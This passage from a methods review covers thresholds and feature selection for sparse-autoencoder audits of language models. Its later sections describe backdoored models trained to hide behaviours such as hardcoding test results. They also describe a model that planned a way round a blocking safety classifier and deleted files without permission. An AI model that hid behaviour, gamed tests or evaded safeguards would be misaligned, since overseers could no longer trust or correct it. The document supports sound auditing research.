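The higher threshold misses 72% of the deceptive tokens but can still find all four deceptive transcripts, because one active token is enough to flag a transcript. It would work badly for finding where in a conversation the deception began. It could also miss a whole transcript if the deception consisted of misleading omissions, because the feature responds only weakly to them.

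Labeling a feature with a high threshold and counting it with a low one is riskier than using either threshold for both. Published labels often come from the strongest activations, while the easiest option for an auditor is to count a feature as present whenever its activation is above zero. She would then report that a feature for explicit lies was active in all 20 transcripts, even though most of the tokens that activated it have nothing to do with lying.

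Precision also depends on how common the concept is. Real transcripts may contain far less deception than this set. With ten times as much honest text of the same kind, the number of wrongly flagged tokens would increase from 120 to 1,200 at the lower threshold and from 2 to 20 at the higher one. Precision would fall to 6% and 58%, while recall would stay the same. An auditor who measures precision on a test set rich in deception can't assume that it will hold on real transcripts.

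Experiments with real models show a similar trade-off. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied concept vectors, directions fitted to examples that people have labeled. They measured how strongly each token aligned with a direction, using images and texts in which the concept's location was known. On one image collection, even at the best layer, a threshold that let through only 2% of tokens without the concept let through only about 40% of tokens with it. In a text example about joy, no threshold separated the joyful tokens from the rest.

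The strongest tokens were much more reliable. Most images that contained a concept had at least one token above that 2% threshold. Using only the strongest tokens to decide whether a concept was present in a whole image or text gave F1 scores of 0.64, 0.70 and 0.45 on three text collections, compared with 0.51, 0.52 and 0.28 for averaging over all tokens. Results got worse when the threshold was low enough to include more than the strongest 5–10% of the concept's own tokens.

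Goldberg and colleagues explain this through attention, which moves information between tokens in a transformer. They prove that if an attention head both reads and writes a concept's direction, the gaps between tokens' values along that direction grow from layer to layer. When a few tokens stand out, the gaps among high values grow fastest, so those tokens move further from the rest. The effect eventually fades as attention concentrates on the most extreme tokens.

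This supports using high reporting thresholds to decide whether a text contains a concept. But the team fitted the directions with labeled data, which an auditor with an SAE feature and an automated label usually doesn't have. If the feature activates most strongly on text about poker, a high threshold will very reliably identify text about poker.

### Thresholds in published work

Neuronpedia's scoring software marks tokens whose activation is at least 0.3 times the highest value in the passage, so the threshold changes from passage to passage. A token with a value of 2.9 gets no mark in a passage with a maximum of 10, but a token with a value of 0.3 gets one in a passage with a maximum of 1. Strong and weak activations get the same marks, so the scorer can't determine whether a label fits only one of them.

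The same software uses a different threshold for its negative examples. Chen explains that it gives each negative as many marks as the average number of tokens with activations above zero in the positives. In the positives themselves, it marks only tokens above 0.3 of the maximum activation. Fewer tokens pass that threshold, so the number of marks can reveal which examples are negative. In the Gemma 2 runs that Chen examined, negatives had 19.9 marks on average and positives had 9.2.

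*LLMSymGuard* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2025) tried three kinds of threshold in a filter that blocks harmful prompts to a small Llama model. Each threshold was a fixed percentile of the feature's values (such as the 90th, 95th or 99th), their mean plus a multiple γ of their standard deviation, or their maximum. All three adapt to a feature's scale, but they can give odd results when a feature is rarely active. Some developers' system cards also use percentiles.

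A percentile threshold depends on whether the percentile includes tokens where the feature is inactive. If a feature is active on 0.5% of tokens, its 99th percentile over all tokens is zero, so a threshold that looks strict accepts every activation. If the percentile covers only active tokens, the threshold accepts just the strongest 1% of activations. Aswal and Hudelot calculate percentiles over all observed values, so their three percentiles could all be zero for very rare features.

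For the mean-based threshold, suppose that a feature has the value a on a share p of tokens and zero elsewhere. The threshold is then

τ = a [p + γ √(p(1 − p))]

With γ = 3, τ rises from about 0.31a at p = 1%, where every activation exceeds it, to exactly a at p = 10%, where none does. Real features have activations of varying strength, so the change is less abrupt, but the formula is still generally stricter for common features than for rare ones. Using the maximum activation as the threshold is stricter still, since no token in the data used to set it can exceed it.

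The study reports only the best threshold for each blocking rule. One filter blocked a prompt if any selected feature exceeded its mean by 3.5 standard deviations on any token. It caught 92.8% of harmful prompts but also blocked 91.2% of harmless ones. Another required eight features to exceed their means by 2.5 standard deviations on the same token. It caught 78.8% of harmful prompts and blocked 21.6% of harmless ones. The second filter blocked far fewer harmless prompts despite its lower threshold for each feature, so how an auditor combines activations can matter more than the threshold. But the results don't isolate the effect of either one because the thresholds and rules changed together.

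*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses one threshold for a whole SAE to measure how common its features are. The threshold is the median of all positive values, pooled across features, and a feature counts as present in an example only if its value is above it. If the median is 4, a feature with values between 1 and 3 on a thousand examples counts as present in none of them. Any ranking of features by how often they are active depends on the choice of threshold.

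### Features that drop out before scoring

An evaluation threshold can exclude a feature before anyone reads its label. Van der Ben and colleagues counted a feature as active if its highest value in the corpus exceeded 0.1 for Pythia or 100 for Apertus. The thresholds differ because the models' activations have very different scales, so an absolute threshold from one study can't be reused for a model with a different scale. The team then compared requiring at least one active passage with requiring at least ten, in samples of 10,000 passages from each corpus.

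| Model and requirement | Pile | C4 | Wikipedia | Code | All four corpora | Any corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, at least one | 258 | 236 | 215 | 223 | 190 | 258 |
| Pythia, ten | 143 | 134 | 131 | 133 | 121 | 143 |
| Apertus, at least one | 244 | 244 | 234 | 221 | 189 | 264 |
| Apertus, ten | 130 | 130 | 128 | 128 | 128 | 130 |

Requiring ten passages removes 45% of the Pythia features and 51% of the Apertus features. Of the Apertus features with at least one passage in any corpus, 72% are active in all four corpora, compared with 98% of those with ten passages. The stricter requirement thus favors features that are active in every corpus, which could make results look more stable across corpora than they would be for the whole dictionary.

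The looser requirement also has a drawback, because some labels are then based on fewer than ten passages. The team describes the selection bias as small, but it may not be for a safety audit, since the features of interest could easily be active in fewer than one in a thousand web passages.

Corpus, context length and dictionary size can all change how many features meet a minimum activation count. In the dictionary of 131,000 features that Paulo and colleagues ran on 10 million tokens, a minimum of 200 activations would have excluded about 30% of features on one web corpus and 15% on text closer to the training data. In a dictionary of 16,000 features for the same model, it would have excluded only about 10% on the web corpus. Splitting the web text into passages of 1,024 tokens instead of 256 reduced the share of features that never activated from 15% to 5%, which suggests that some features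 need a long context to activate.

Aswal and Hudelot used the mean value instead of a count and discarded features with a mean of 0.005 or less, which left 473 of 8,192 features. The mean depends on both how often a feature is active and how strongly. A feature with a value of 10 on one token in 10,000 has a mean of 0.001 and would be discarded, while a feature with a value of 0.01 on every token would stay. An auditor looking for rare but strong signals would want to keep the first feature and discard the second.

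### Whether features respond to new examples

The more reliably a feature responds to its concept, the more an auditor can infer when the feature is inactive. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this reliability without using labels. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages that activated it and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts with the same properties. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activated it. This is a form of recall, measured on text that resembles the feature's own examples instead of text that fits a label.

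Most features had high sensitivity. The average was between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features for Gemma 2 2B, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in dictionaries of about a million. SAEs that activate more features per token had more sensitive features.

A high autointerpretability score did not guarantee high sensitivity. In one of the largest dictionaries, 1,347 tested features scored at least 0.9, but 82 of them were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. People rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from the original examples, almost the same as the 83% for real examples, so poor imitations can't explain most of the failures. A few features may have failed because the new texts began with the relevant word, so no context came before it.

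These averages exclude any feature that was inactive on more than 10% of its own examples after those examples were shortened to about 20 tokens. This filter removed 51% of the eligible features in the smaller of these dictionaries and 79% in the largest. The excluded features probably include many that depend on longer context.

Larger dictionaries still had less sensitive features when Tian and colleagues tried other cut-offs for this filter, and when they adjusted for how often features were active. The average sensitivity is less certain. For a separate group of smaller SAEs, their table gives an average of 0.830 before filtering and 0.983 after. That column may instead show how often features were active on the shortened examples, because standard SAEs rank second of seven designs on Gemma in it, while the text describes them as the worst.

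The team used a single activation threshold, counting any value above zero as a success, and named activation strength as a subject for future work. Raising the threshold can lower sensitivity but can't increase it. If a feature is active on nine of ten new texts but exceeds half its maximum activation on only three, its sensitivity is 0.9 with a threshold of zero and 0.3 with a threshold of half the maximum. An auditor who reports only strong activations therefore can't cite the published averages as evidence that she would have noticed the concept.

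Lowering the threshold doesn't fix every case of poor sensitivity. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive because a more specific one activates in its place. For example, a feature for mathematics may have a value of zero on a passage about algebra if the dictionary also has a feature for algebra. The auditor will then miss the general feature at any reporting threshold and has to find the specific one.

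## How analysts choose which features to inspect

An auditor with a dictionary of 65,536 features ranks them by some rule and inspects perhaps the top 20, so the rule determines which features can appear in her report. Common rules often rank different features highest. Some published results also look better than they should because researchers used the same data to choose features and evaluate them.

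### Nine selection rules

| Rule | What the auditor computes | What it favors | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label search | Matches between labels and words such as "test" | Features whose labels use the expected words | Relevant features with narrow, vague or wrong labels |
| Largest activation | Highest value, or share of all feature values, on the audited text | Features that are strong on almost any text | Weak but specific signals |
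| Firing frequency | Share of tokens or texts on which the feature is active | Common, general features | Rare features |
| Difference between two prompt sets or models | Mean value in one minus mean value in the other, often divided by the spread | Anything that differs between them, including length and topic | Concepts equally present in both |
| Correlation | Correlation between the feature's value and a behavior across prompts | Features that accompany the behavior | Features that drive the behavior but hardly vary across the prompts |
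| Probe coefficient | Slope of a linear model that predicts the behavior from the feature | Features whose small changes accompany large changes in behavior | Features active on tokens that the probe doesn't read |
| Gradient attribution | Size of a planned change to the feature times the output's sensitivity to it | Features whose removal should change the output | Effects that appear only under large changes |
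| Ablation effect | Change in the output when the feature is set to zero | Features the output depends on | Features whose near-duplicates can replace them |
| Autointerpretability score | A scorer's success with the feature's label | Simple patterns that are easy to describe | Complex features, and relevance to the question |

Ranking features by activation tends to give analysts a list with many near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, call a feature dominant if it contributes a large share of all feature values on the average token. They counted two features as near-duplicates if the cosine similarity between their decoder directions was above 0.7. In the median SAE, the most dominant quarter of features had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature.

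Dominant features were also slightly harder to describe. A scorer used each feature's label to rank three passages by how active the feature was, with one passage each for strong, moderate and weak activity. It ranked all three correctly 61.8% of the time for the dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest, compared with one time in six by guessing. The difference did not appear in two of the seven SAE designs, Gated and JumpReLU.

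### Different winners from the same data

Auditors who agree to compare two prompt sets must still decide how to measure the difference. Suppose an auditor runs 100 test prompts and 100 ordinary prompts and records each feature's highest value on each prompt. The features in this example are invented, and each has one fixed value whenever it is active, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
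|---|---|---|---|
| Test prompts on which it is active | 90 | 20 | 60 |
| Ordinary prompts on which it is active | 80 | 0 | 10 |
| Value when active | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Difference in mean value | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Ratio of frequencies | 1.1 | infinite | 6 |
| Cohen's d | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

Feature A has the largest difference in means, but it is active on most prompts of both kinds. Feature B has the highest ratio, but it is inactive on 80% of the test prompts. Feature C has the largest Cohen's d because its values vary little. All three measures are standard, and an auditor who inspects only the top-ranked feature will inspect a different one depending on which measure they use.

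*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) compares four published rules for selecting features by using the selected features for steering. Steering means adding feature directions to a model's internal state to change its behavior. One rule uses mutual information, which measures how much a feature's value reveals about the behavior. The table gives the success rates for changing the sentiment of a text.

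| Rule | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.2% | 38.5% |
| Difference in mean value | 59.7% | 46.9% |
| Difference in frequency | 47.4% | 47.6% |
| Both differences | 45.1% | 50.0% |
| Mutual information | 65.6% | 44.4% |

Mutual information was the best rule on Llama and the worst on Gemma, and the reverse was true for the rule requiring both differences. An auditor therefore can't rely on a rule just because it worked on another model.

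The team also kept the 50 top-ranked features, drew another 50 at random from ranks 51 to 150, and repeated the draw 32 times. Some of these sets steered better than the original top 100, but a few of 32 attempts could beat one fixed set by chance, so this is weak evidence against the ranking. Feature splitting provides better evidence. An SAE can divide one concept among several similar features, only some of which rank high. When Liu and colleagues included these similar features, success rose in all 24 comparisons, by between 0.02 and 4.5 percentage points.

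### What a contrast picks out

Comparing two sets of prompts picks out features that respond to any difference between them, which may not be the difference the auditor had in mind. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that seemed to represent reasoning. They compared worked-out reasoning with general text from the Pile and kept the 100 features with the largest Cohen's d. They then inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into ordinary text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning data, this raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features.

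That range includes small effects, and the team tried several ways of inserting tokens and counted the strongest result. Large effects were less common, appearing in 23% to 66% of features in the 14 combinations that the paper describes in most detail. Even at those rates, many apparent reasoning features respond to a few words.

The team then examined 248 of the features that had passed. Gemini 3 Pro had up to ten rounds to write ordinary text that strongly activated a feature and to reword reasoning so that it barely activated the feature. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases like "Let's break down" or "We are given". The test is demanding, and it is unclear how many features for simpler concepts would pass it. The study also doesn't rule out that a model represents reasoning across many features.

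Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect such results. They model the activation on a reasoning text as

h = a v₁ + b g

where v₁ is a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and g is variation spread evenly over k − 1 other directions. An SAE pays a penalty λ for each unit of feature value. The cue is concentrated in one direction and easily worth the penalty, while the rest is thinly spread. The share of the spread-out part that the features keep is at most

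√(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, with u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

If λ is 0.2b, the limit is 48% for 100 directions and 0.3% for 900. This highly simplified model gives one reason why a contrast may find cues more easily than it finds the behavior itself. In the hypothetical audit for being tested, the cue might be a list of answer options.

Researchers can compare two models on the same prompts, so that differences in feature activation don't come from the prompts. Several teams do this to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave more broadly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) ranks features of OpenAI's GPT-4o by how much their average activation rose after this training, and keeps 1,000 candidates. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) also trains a second model on harmless data about the same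 subject, so that changes caused by the subject alone cancel out. It keeps the 200 features with the largest increases and the 200 with the largest decreases, and the researchers then choose among them by label. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) ranks features by how strongly their directions belong to one model rather than the other, and keeps three.

A short list of features takes less work to test but may omit the feature that matters. The listed features are only candidates, because training also changes features unrelated to misbehavior. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) therefore uses activation changes only in the first of its three stages, and later separates features that cause the misbehavior from those that accompany it.

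### How many hits chance produces

Testing every feature in a large dictionary can produce many false positives. Suppose an auditor tests each of 65,536 features for a difference between two prompt sets and keeps those with p below 0.001. If no feature truly differs, about 66 will still pass (65,536 × 0.001 ≈ 66). If 100 features truly differ and all of them pass, her list will have about 165 entries, and about 40% of them will be false positives.

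The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate she will accept by the number of tests. For a 5% risk of even one false hit, each feature needs

p ≤ 0.05 / 65,536 ≈ 0.00000076

or about 7.6 in 10 million. Small audits can't reach this. With ten test prompts and ten ordinary ones, there are 184,756 ways to divide the 20 prompts into two groups of ten. A test that compares the real division with all the others can't give a p-value below 1 in 184,756, or 5.4 in a million, even if the feature separates the two sets perfectly.

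The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false hits in the list instead of the risk of having any. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, in position i, that satisfies

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i / m) × q

where q is the share of false hits she will accept. She keeps that feature and every feature before it. With ten features and q = 10%, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and so on. Suppose that the four smallest p-values are 0.002, 0.009, 0.034 and 0.038, and the rest exceed 0.2. The third is above its limit, but the fourth is below its own, so she keeps all four. Bonferroni at 10% would keep two. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways, and features that split a concept between them may not meet this condition.

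Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a method that can handle related features. It creates a knockoff for each feature, an artificial copy with the same correlations to the other features but no information of its own about the outcome. A single linear classifier then uses the originals and the copies to predict the outcome. If b is a feature's coefficient and b̃ is its copy's, the feature gets

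W = |b| − |b̃|

A feature that adds no information is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of features that lose by at least t is therefore an estimate of how many of those that win by at least t are false. The method uses the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

Enkhbayar applied the method to a dictionary of 32,768 features for Pythia 70M, using 4,096 movie-review sentences labeled positive or negative. With q = 10%, 129 features passed the threshold of 0.158. If the guarantee holds, about 13 of them are false positives on average.

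The guarantee requires knowing the distribution of the features, which Enkhbayar approximated with a bell curve. SAE features are never negative and often exactly zero, so the approximation is poor and the true error rate could be higher than 10%. The test also covered only the 512 features with the highest average activation. This filter ignored the sentiment labels, so it doesn't bias the test toward sentiment features, but it removed 98% of the dictionary, including most rare features. The results come from one layer, one task and one random seed. Another seed would create different copies and might select other features.

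Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the 512 features are noise or spurious for this task. That doesn't follow, because the method tests whether a feature adds information beyond the other 511. Two near-duplicate features that track sentiment may both fail.

None of these corrections would help with the cues that Ma and colleagues found, because a feature for such a cue truly differs between the two sets of prompts.

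### Why association need not predict an intervention

Auditors often say that a model uses a feature, meaning that changing the feature would change the output. Suppose that two features always have the same value on natural prompts, but the model's answer depends only on the second. Both features then have the same correlation with the answer, however many natural prompts the analyst observes, even though removing the first would not change the answer.

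*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this argument. Natural prompts only show how the output responds to changes in the directions where activations vary from prompt to prompt. An intervention usually moves the activation partly in some other direction, so the same observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

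An auditor with access to the model can get the missing information from gradients, which measure how the output responds to a very small change in each part of the activation. Averaged over prompts, the predicted effect is

α = average of (planned change × gradient)

Ablating a feature removes its contribution at every token where it is active. If a feature is active on only one token, with a value of 4, and the output rises by 0.05 per unit of the feature's value there, the predicted effect of removing it is −0.2. One backward pass per prompt gives this prediction for every feature. Measuring real ablations of 65,536 features on 200 prompts would take about 13 million runs.

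The team compared this prediction with one from a linear probe on four model-SAE pairs, with tasks such as naming capitals, completing patterns and simple arithmetic. The probe predicts the answer's log-probability from how strongly the activation at the last token points along the feature's direction. They then ablated single features and checked how often each prediction had the right sign.

| Model | Gradient | Probe |
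|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% |

These numbers make the probe look worse than it is. It predicts no change whenever the feature is inactive at the last token, and the team counted a prediction of zero as wrong, so guessing would not score 50%. In a related comparison, the probe and the gradient both predicted a non-negligible effect for 331 combinations of feature and task. They agreed on the sign for 217 (66%), which is better than chance but not good enough for an audit.

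Guo and colleagues break the gap between the probe's prediction, ρ, and the gradient's prediction into three parts:

ρ − α = curvature + omitted variables − covariance

The curvature term arises because a straight line fitted across prompts can have a different slope from the model's local response. The omitted-variable term covers anything that changes with the feature in natural text but not in the intervention, such as the second of the two matching features. The covariance term matters if a feature tends to be strongest on the prompts where the model is most sensitive to it.

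The team also compared gradients with other rules for choosing features. Each rule selected up to ten features, and the team ablated them together on new prompts. In all 28 combinations of model and task, the features chosen by gradient changed the answer more than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe coefficient. In 24 of the 28, they also changed it more than those chosen by difference in means. The team planned this comparison after seeing its main results. The comparison also favors the gradient rule, because that rule selects for the same kind of effect that the comparison measures. A large effect on the answer also doesn't show what a feature represents.

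Gradient predictions are reliable only for small changes to a feature. The gradient correctly predicted which candidate feature would have the strongest steering response in all 28 cases when the changes were small. It did so in 16 cases when the team raised features by their maximum observed value, and in 5 when they raised them by five times that value. Random choice would be correct in about three.

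### Features that detect and features that steer

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separate features that detect patterns in the input from features that affect the output. For each feature, they list the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and take the highest-ranked token from the list. They then compute

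P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is the increase in P caused by amplifying the feature.

Features rarely had both a high input score and a strong effect on the model's output. A feature from layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B activated strongly on the word "primary", but amplifying it had little effect until the model began to repeat "school". A feature from layer 22 had an input score of zero, yet amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. An auditor who wants to know whether a model detects that it is being tested may need a feature like the first, while a developer who wants to change the model's behavior needs one like the second.

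The team reports that discarding features with low output scores improves steering two- to threefold. The threefold figure comes from comparing results on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, with scores that the benchmark's creators had published. In the team's own runs, the filter raised the average score from 0.293 to 0.546 (a factor of 1.9) at one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 (a factor of 1.2) at another.

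A good autointerpretability score is not a reliable sign that a feature will steer well. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and ranked them by average autointerpretability score and by steering score. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.298, so they agreed on the order of roughly 65% of SAE pairs. The correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features per token and close to zero or negative among those with 520 or more.

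The team then kept only the features that most changed the model's next-token predictions, and reported that the correlation with interpretability disappeared (−0.069). But this second figure uses each SAE's percentage improvement after selection rather than its steering score. An SAE that already steered well has less room to improve, so the two correlations aren't directly comparable. Both also compare whole SAEs, so an auditor choosing among features within one SAE can't assume the same relationship holds.

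### Layer, token position and prompts

An auditor has to choose which layers to search before applying any selection rule. Arad and colleagues found high input scores mostly in the first half of the network and high output scores mostly in the last third, with low scores for both in between. A search for features with high output scores will therefore find little in an early layer, even if the model recognizes tests there.

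The choice of token positions also affects which features are selected. In three of the four models that Guo and colleagues studied, the last-token probe estimated an effect of almost zero for 29% to 37% of the selected features, even though their predicted ablation effect was non-negligible. Nearly all of these features were never active on the last token. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* averages over all tokens except those in the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation). This is sensible but would hide a feature that responds to those instructions. Ma and colleagues instead take the highest value in each text. In a text of 50 tokens, a feature with a value of 10 on one token and 0 on the rest ranks above a feature with a value of 1 on every token if the auditor uses the maximum, but below it if the auditor uses the average (0.2 against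 1).

The choice of prompts can introduce accidental differences. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that shared the same task, answer, and length. When they pooled the prompts across groups, differences between the groups accounted for most of the typical probe coefficient.

Nine ranking rules, four layers, three ways to treat token positions and two prompt sets give 216 possible rankings of features. A statistical correction for the 65,536 features in one dictionary doesn't account for an auditor who tries several of these rankings and reports the most interesting one.

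### Filtering before scoring

Filtering features changes what their average score means. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) present an SAE that chooses a layer separately for each token. They count a feature as interpretable if its activation exceeds 15 in at least four contexts. In their SAE, 5,319 of the 16,384 features meet this standard, compared with 2,916 in a TopK SAE of the same size. GPT-4o then rated 100 randomly chosen features from each for coherence on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.44 for their SAE and 4.15 for the TopK SAE.

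The main text doesn't specify whether the 100 features came from the whole dictionary or only from those that had passed the filter, but it describes the sample immediately after the filter. If the sample came from the filtered features, the averages describe only 32% of one dictionary and 18% of the other. If the discarded features would have averaged 2, the averages for the whole dictionaries would be 2.8 and 2.4. The new SAE would still score higher, but 4.44 would greatly overstate the quality of a typical feature. The filter also measures strength, not interpretability, so calling every feature that passes it "interpretable" assumes the result before GPT-4o has rated any of them.

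The same problem affects the AxBench comparison. Each AxBench feature belongs to a concept, so discarding a feature also discards its concept. Arad and colleagues compare their average on the remaining features with other methods' published averages on the full set. Their filter helps someone who is free to choose among features, but not an auditor whose concept was discarded. Wang and colleagues tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the group that steered best, which would raise the reported average even if the groups differed only by chance.

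Selecting the features with the highest autointerpretability scores also favors features that scored well by chance. Suppose that 1,000 features all have a true detection score of 0.70, and that chance moves each measured score by about 0.05, roughly as much as a new draw did in the experiments of van der Ben and colleagues. The ten highest scores will average about 0.83. On fresh passages, the same ten features will average 0.70, and a different ten will probably score highest.

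### Exploration and confirmation

Auditors can legitimately search a dictionary freely for features that nobody thought of in advance, using several rules, following surprising labels and changing their prompts along the way. But it is a mistake to report a feature found this way as if they had set out to test that feature alone. Suppose 5% of labels in a dictionary sound as if they could be about being tested. An auditor who inspects 20 features unrelated to tests then has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one such label.

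An auditor reporting an exploratory result should say how she found it: "Among 65,536 features ranked by difference in means, we inspected 20, and the label of feature 902 suggests evaluation." To claim that the feature responds to tests, she has to settle on the feature, the activation threshold and the expected result, and then check the claim on prompts she didn't use in the search. Guo and colleagues kept 7,063 prompts for selecting features and 1,755 others for measuring effects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* ranks features and then steers the model with each of its 1,000 candidates. If an auditor then reports only the few that worked best, she has made another selection and needs to check the size of their effects on new prompts too.

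## Where these choices appear in published audits

An auditor working on a real model has to reduce an enormous number of feature activations to a list short enough to read. Two teams that published audits in 2026 explained how they did this, one for a benchmark with known answers and the other for a developer's own new model. Both described feature selection in much more detail than feature labeling.

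### A benchmark with known answers

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested which tools help an auditor find a hidden behavior. They trained each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess to it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about its behavior. A run succeeded if another language model judged any of the guesses correct. The team ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

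One of the tools lists SAE features. It works in five steps:

1. Run the target model on 50 fixed prompts and record its activations at layer 50.
2. At each token, keep the 50 features with the highest values.
3. Look up their labels, which come from Goodfire, the company that released the SAE.
4. Have Claude Haiku 4.5 discard features that it considers low-level or syntactic.
5. Have the same model rate how well each token's features fit a common theme, and drop every token that scores below 0.4.

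With 20 tokens per prompt, the second step would leave 50,000 activations (50 × 20 × 50), so the tool needs a filter. But both filters use the feature labels, so Goodfire's wording affects what reaches the agent, and the team doesn't report how Goodfire wrote or scored the labels. The coherence filter could also remove useful evidence, because a token with one relevant active feature and 49 unrelated ones gets a low score and the tool drops it.

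The team chose the 0.4 cut-off by trying 11 values on 12 of the 56 models, using the single prompt "What is your goal?" They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 what the hidden behavior was and had it judge, for each value, how often the remaining features gave strong evidence of that behavior. An auditor of a new model can't tune a cut-off this way because nobody knows what hidden behavior to look for. She would have to use 0.4 without knowing whether it suits her model and prompts.

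The SAE tool gave the agent little benefit on any type of model. With only a chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools used another language model to write dozens of varied prompts and did not look inside the target model. One had the target continue a text (58.0% success), another had it write the user's next message (53.2%), and the third had it finish a reply that began with prepared words (51.6%). Tools that read or changed activations helped on some models but lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points, on average, on models with stronger training against confessing.

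The SAE tool did help with one model that was skeptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behavior in 8 of 16 runs with the tool, compared with 1 of 16 without it. If the tool made no difference, a gap this large would occur about 0.8% of the time for any one model, but the team could pick its example from 56 models. This model was also one of the 12 that the team had used to tune the cut-off. The agent's questions are better evidence that the features helped, because it asked about AI policy after seeing features about AI governance and criticism of government. Three other tools did better on the same model, with 14 or 15 successes.

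One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The selection rule worked, and the tool found a feature with a relevant label, "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". But the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behavior.

The team tested one dictionary at one layer with one fairly small agent, so these results don't show that SAEs are useless for audits. Goodfire made the SAE for the original Llama model, so the SAE may also lack a feature for a behavior that the team added later.

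### How Anthropic searched Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a search through transcripts from the model's training. An automated pipeline wrote pairs of contrasting prompts for concepts such as deception, unsafe behavior, distress and evaluation awareness, and used them to find matching SAE features. Researchers added features they had noticed in individual transcripts. The pipeline then flagged a transcript if a feature's highest value was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, for example because the model was only reading about deception. Researchers read the most concerning of the remaining groups.

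The table compares what the two teams reported.

| Choice | AuditBench's SAE tool | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 50 fixed prompts | Periodic samples of training transcripts, number not given |
| Dictionary | Goodfire's SAE, layer 50 | Anthropic's own SAE, about two thirds of the way through the model, size not given |
| Passages, explainer and prompt behind the labels | Not given | Not given |
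| Label scores | Not given | Not given |
| Rule for selecting features | 50 highest values per token | Contrasting prompts, plus features that researchers noticed |
| Threshold | Coherence of 0.4 | 99th percentile of a calibration set, contents not given |
| What the team discarded | Low-level features and incoherent tokens | Groups of transcripts that Claude found uninteresting, number not given |
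| Follow-up | The agent questions the model | Reading transcripts, steering, a second interpretability method |

The number of flagged transcripts is weak evidence about the model. By design, each feature flags about 1% of transcripts that resemble the calibration set, even if nothing is wrong. If Anthropic monitored 50 independent features, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would get at least one flag (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The evidence comes from reading the transcripts that the features flag.

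Still, Anthropic sometimes relies heavily on a label to interpret a transcript. In one training episode, the model had to delete some files, but a bug left it without a tool to do so, so it emptied them instead. A feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model planned this. Anthropic describes the model as internally representing this action as morally wrong. If another explainer had labeled the same feature "regret about a mistake", the episode would seem much less serious. Readers can partly check the label because Anthropic prints the passages that activate the feature most strongly and the tokens the feature promotes. However, the strongest passages often make a feature look narrower than it is.

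Anthropic drew a more careful conclusion in another episode, in which a safety classifier had blocked the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script and the model planned a way around the block. Features for policy violations and secrecy were active. However, free-text descriptions of the activations, produced by a second method, suggested that the model treated its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic therefore concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a judgment that doing so was wrong.

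Anthropic has continued to use white-box analysis, which examines a model's internals, in its testing. The company used the same kind of monitoring on Claude Opus 4.7. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists white-box work among the topics of the system card for those two models, which came out in November.

### Steering as a check on labels

Anthropic used steering to test whether some of these internal patterns affect behavior. In one experiment, researchers took real coding sessions in which Claude had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and cut each one off just before that action. They then let the model continue while amplifying or inhibiting one candidate direction at a time.

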